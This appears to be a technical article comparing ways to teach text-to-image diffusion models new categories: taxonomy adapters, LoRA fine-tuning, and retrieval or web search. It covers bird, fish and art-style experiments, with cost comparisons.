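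Stable Diffusion is the hardest source of prior exposure to rule out. Its denoiser learned from hundreds of millions of web images, and CUB consists mostly of North American birds, which people photograph often. So none of the 51 species is known to be absent from the source data. The test does show that the adapter can draw a species correctly without having trained on it.

A harder test used 100 fish species that neither BioCLIP nor the adapter had trained on. The adapter generated the right species 8.3% of the time, compared with 1.9% for the best unadapted model. This is a real improvement, but most of the images still showed the wrong species. The adapter's FID was also worse than Stable Diffusion 3.5's, at 82.5 compared with 64.8.

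### How a name can stand in for photographs

Let z be BioCLIP's description of a species. Leaving out a normalization step, the adapter computes what that species contributes to the picture as

V_taxa = zM

with the same matrix M for every species. Suppose that one number in z is high for birds with streaked breasts and another for birds with yellow crowns. (The real numbers are not so tidy.) If the training set has plenty of streaked birds and plenty of yellow-crowned ones, training sets M so that each number adds its own feature. A new bird with both can then get both, even though no training image showed the combination.

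A separate LoRA for species k has no such connection to the others, because its update B_k A_k depends only on images of that species. Without images there is no gradient, so B_k stays at zero and the model's output doesn't change. A table of class labels has the same weakness, because a new label's row keeps its random starting values until the model is trained on an image with that label.

The shared approach needs a description that puts the new species in the right place. If BioCLIP was not trained on a species, it has to rely on relatives that share parts of its classification, or on the words themselves. In one experiment on familiar species, replacing the upper ranks with those of another species lowered accuracy only from 73.6% to 71.1%, while shuffling the order of the ranks lowered it to 43.4%. This suggests that the lowest ranks carry most of the information about a known species.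 The family and genus should matter more for an unknown species, but the experiment did not test any.

The researchers also made up a bird name by joining the genus name of one species to the species name of another, Ploceus ocularis. The resulting picture had the black eye line of Ploceus ocularis. This fits the idea that parts of a name can carry separate features, but nobody can check the picture's accuracy because the bird doesn't exist.

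Related species are a poor guide to the traits that set a species apart. If a newly discovered mushroom differs from the rest of its genus only in its gills, the adapter will probably draw the gills typical of the genus. Objects such as fidget spinners don't belong to a genus, so the adapter has no related species to draw on. The same design could work for toys, but only with an encoder that had learned how toy names relate to appearance.

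### Does a larger base model help?

Adaptation with the taxonomy adapter seems to scale to thousands of categories, including absent ones. On the 650 birds, moving from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the larger SDXL lowered FID from 17.08 to 13.39. The two models also differ in their text encoders and training, so size may not be the reason.

LoRA gave the opposite result. On the 1,103 species, accuracy after LoRA training was 30.7% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 3.5% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 1.8% for FLUX.1-dev. The larger models may have trained too little. They trained for 50,000 steps with rank-16 adapters, and if they used the same four processors as the taxonomy adapter, they processed about a quarter as many images. In the earlier bird test, newer versions of Stable Diffusion also did worse with an unchanged fine-tuning recipe.

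In a controlled comparison, *Bigger is not Always Better* (Mei, Tu and colleagues, 2024) trained text-to-image models of 39 million to 5 billion weights on the same set of about 600 million captioned images, for the same number of steps. The models were then fine-tuned to sharpen low-resolution photographs. Larger models gave better results, and small models did not match them even with longer fine-tuning.

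Sharpening photographs is a new task for a model, but it doesn't add a new category. Mei and colleagues also taught the models individual subjects with DreamBooth, which is closer to adding a category, but they compared the results only by eye. Models with 83 to 223 million weights performed alike, and those with 318 million to 2 billion were clearly better as a group. Within the larger group, extra size made no obvious difference. Current base models are all well above the size at which results improved, so this comparison gives little reason to expect that a still larger model would be easier to adapt.

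Less evidence exists on how the amount of pretraining data affects adaptation. For image recognition, *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that the amount of pretraining data affected performance on new tasks most, followed by model size and then the amount of fine-tuning data. No comparable study of image generation seems to exist. Such a study would have to vary only the pretraining data, then adapt each model to the same new category.

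### Removing art from pretraining and adding it back

The content of the source data may matter more than its size. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained a text-to-image model with the architecture of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 9.1 million photographs, after removing every image whose caption or CLIP features suggested art. They then tried to teach the model art from a few examples.

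They also trained a new autoencoder on photographs and replaced CLIP with BERT, a text encoder that has never processed an image. BERT may connect "Monet" with "water lilies", but it can't have learned what a brushstroke looks like.

One of the researchers then checked 10,000 of the remaining images by hand. About 70 contained some kind of art, mostly sculptures, logos and installations, but none contained a painting. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.03% (at 95% confidence), or about 2,700 paintings in the full set. Even so, this check is far better than those behind most claims about unseen categories.

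Ren and colleagues trained a LoRA for each of 17 artists on 9 to 50 paintings, 22 on average. For a painting x with caption c, and the same caption c* with a style phrase added, the loss is

L = || e - f_new(x_t, t, c*) ||^2 + 50 || f_base(x_t, t, c) - f_new(x_t, t, c) ||^2

The second term works like drift correction for prompts without the style phrase, so it ties the style to that phrase. Without this term, similarity to the artist's style was 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the full method.

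The adapted photograph-only model learned artistic styles successfully. For restyling existing pictures, people rated its results about as highly as those from a similar adapter on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The researchers estimate that around a third of Stable Diffusion 1.4's training images contain artwork. For new pictures, 76% preferred the adapted photograph-only model to Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name. A rank-1 LoRA matched the styles better than a rank-64 one (0.29 against 0.21), although the larger adapter preserved more of the original picture. A very small update can therefore be enough even for a kind of image that was almost entirely missing from the training data.

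Textual Inversion, however, could not find any input that made the photograph-only model generate images in van Gogh's style, though it could for Stable Diffusion 1.4. This is the clearest evidence that light fine-tuning can give a model an ability that no prompt could have elicited.

A painting style is still a favourable case, because the boats and riverbanks in the paintings also appear in photographs. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent experiment for an object, except with the small models that researchers train class by class in continual learning. The experiment would involve removing every image of an object, such as a fidget spinner, from the source data, training a large model, and then fine-tuning it on a few of those images.

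Supplying a reference image instead of training helps only if the base model can use what the image shows. In the same study, StyleAligned, a method that copies the style of a reference image during generation, scored 0.47 for style similarity on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only 0.22 on the photograph-only model, where the LoRA scored 0.34.

### Looking things up before drawing

*World-to-Image* (Son, Oh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can look up unfamiliar objects to help draw them, with no training. The system first generates a picture from the user's prompt. GPT-4o then examines the picture and rewrites the prompt, searches Google for reference photographs, or does both, and the image model OmniGen2 generates a new picture. By default, the system runs two rounds and returns the best picture it has made.

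For their test, they wrote 100 prompts about memes, recent events, fictional characters, celebrities and niche concepts. Some mention things from after 2024, while others combine two older subjects. A language model scored how accurately each picture matched its prompt:

| Version | Accuracy to prompt (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| OmniGen2 alone | 75.5 |
| With prompt rewriting | 76.4 |
| With reference photographs | 79.7 |
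| With both | 86.8 |

The combination helps more than either part would suggest. But even the weaker systems score suspiciously high. Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, got 67.3, and SDXL got 81.5 without any search on the prompts about news and recent events. Either many of these prompts need little new knowledge, or the judge gives high scores to images that lack it. The system also uses a language model's grades to help choose its best picture, so it partly optimises for the kind of score used to test it.

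*Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test. Its 751 prompts are based on requests on a commercial image platform, and each has its own checklist. For example, the checklist for a celebrity hoeing a field in 1970s China includes questions about her face, her clothes and the shape of the hoe. On the 651 prompts that require outside knowledge, FLUX.2-klein-9B scored 24.2 out of 100 on the checklists, Google's Nano Banana Pro 64.4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 71.2.

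Wang and colleagues attribute the commercial systems' lead to built-in search, including live web search in GPT-Image-2. Search probably explains part of the lead, but GPT-Image-2 may also be a better image model, since it scored 75.1 to FLUX's 36.8 on image quality, which is supposed to be independent of knowledge.

They also found that looking things up can do harm. These are the overall scores for Qwen-Image-2:

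| Prompts | No search | Always search | Selective search |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can already handle | 70.7 | 60.4 | 76.5 |
| Need reference pictures | 37.2 | 45.3 | 49.1 |
| Need facts | 22.9 | 32.1 | 34.1 |

A misleading reference sometimes led the model to replace a correct detail with a wrong one. In other cases, the model copied the reference's background and layout along with the object. The open models in the study tended to reproduce everything in a reference. The remedy was to send each reference photograph with a sentence specifying what to take from it, such as the colour of a robe.

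The scores for selective search somewhat overstate the benefit of search. For each prompt, selective search compares the image made with search to the one made without it and keeps the better one. Choosing the better of two images would raise the score even if search were useless.

### What should a model learn, and what should it look up?

Wang and colleagues propose a rule for dividing the work. For a piece of knowledge k, compare the average quality Q of the pictures with and without search results. The model counts as having internalized k if

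average of ( Q(with search for k) - Q(without search) ) < ε

where ε is a small tolerance. This identifies when searching is a waste of time, but it doesn't identify what the model knows. If a model can't draw a fidget spinner even with a photograph in front of it, search brings no improvement, and the rule files spinners under things already learned.

Their training method has two stages. In the first, the image model uses search results to make several pictures for each prompt. A judge ranks the pictures, and training makes the best more likely and the worst less likely. In the second, an 8-billion-parameter language model learns from successful examples when that image model needs search results. With FLUX.2-klein-4B, the score on the 651 difficult prompts rose from 26.4 to 29.2 after the first stage and to 31.8 after the second. Without search, the trained image model scored 25.0.

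Those gains are modest, and the image model may have made them without learning to draw anything new, because the judge also rewards composition and realism. Of the 31,537 people, characters and objects in the collection behind the prompts, 93.1% appear only once, so many of those in the test prompts were probably never in the training prompts. This variety is the best argument for search, since no training set could cover it.

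### Retrieval against fine-tuning on 196 unusual objects

*MV-RAG* (Dayani, Benishu and Benaim, 2025) compared retrieval directly with fine-tuning. Its system draws an object from four sides, which is harder than drawing one picture because the views have to be consistent. It finds up to four photographs of the object, turns each into 16 vectors with a CLIP image encoder and a small trained network, and feeds the vectors to the denoiser through extra cross-attention, much as the taxonomy adapter does with its descriptions. Training took about three hours on one A100 and doesn't have to be repeated for new objects.

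The system also estimates how much the base model relies on the photographs to depict the category. It generates a quick draft without them and uses DINOv2 to compare the draft with the photographs. If the draft already resembles them, the system gives more weight to the prompt, and otherwise it gives more weight to the photographs.

The test set has 196 rare or unfamiliar objects. For the fine-tuning baseline, Dayani and colleagues trained a separate DreamBooth model for 600 steps on the retrieved photographs of each object.

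| Method | Likeness (DINOv2) | Likeness (CLIP) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, prompt only | 33.1 | 66.5 | 76.7 |
| Separate DreamBooth model per object | 36.2 | 66.1 | 82.7 |
| MV-Adapter, one reference photograph | 49.1 | 69.7 | 72.7 |
| Retrieval with several photographs | 50.2 | 71.8 | 54.8 |

Fine-tuning barely improved on the base model. One reason may be that the photographs show different examples of a category, such as the same model of car in several colours, while DreamBooth is designed for a single subject. The researchers also had to write their own version of this baseline because no official training code was available, and they report results for only one training length. The result is therefore evidence against that recipe, but not necessarily against a well-tuned LoRA.

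"Unfamiliar" overstates how new these categories are, too. The set includes the Peugeot 202 and the Bucovina shepherd dog. The researchers chose names far from any text in training, but the system is built on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which was trained on web images and can already draw old cars and large dogs. Even with photographs to work from, the system had difficulty with fine details and could not reproduce the markings on a hoverfly's back.

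Finding the right photographs is a separate problem. When a search matched words, 85% of its top five results showed the right object, compared with 54% when it compared CLIP's text and image features. CLIP scored the labels "dog" and "Bucovina shepherd dog" almost equally, so its scores barely favored the right breed. The test was also easy for the word search, because the collection always contained the correct photographs.

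### The cost of one more category

| Approach | Training in advance | For each new category | For each picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate LoRA on FLUX | None | Photographs and one to three hours of training | Nothing extra |
| Taxonomy adapter | About 96 GPU-hours for 17,400 fish | A classification | Extra cross-attention |
| Retrieval adapter (four views) | About 3 GPU-hours | Photographs in a searchable collection | A search, a short draft and extra cross-attention |
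| Web search and prompt rewriting | None | Nothing | Up to two rounds of searching, rewriting and redrawing |

Fine-tuning takes time once per category, while searching adds time to every picture. If a LoRA takes two hours to train and a search adds 20 seconds per picture, the LoRA saves time only after 360 pictures. A LoRA therefore suits a toy company that needs thousands of pictures of its new spinner, but a reference photograph is better for someone who wants a single picture for a birthday card.
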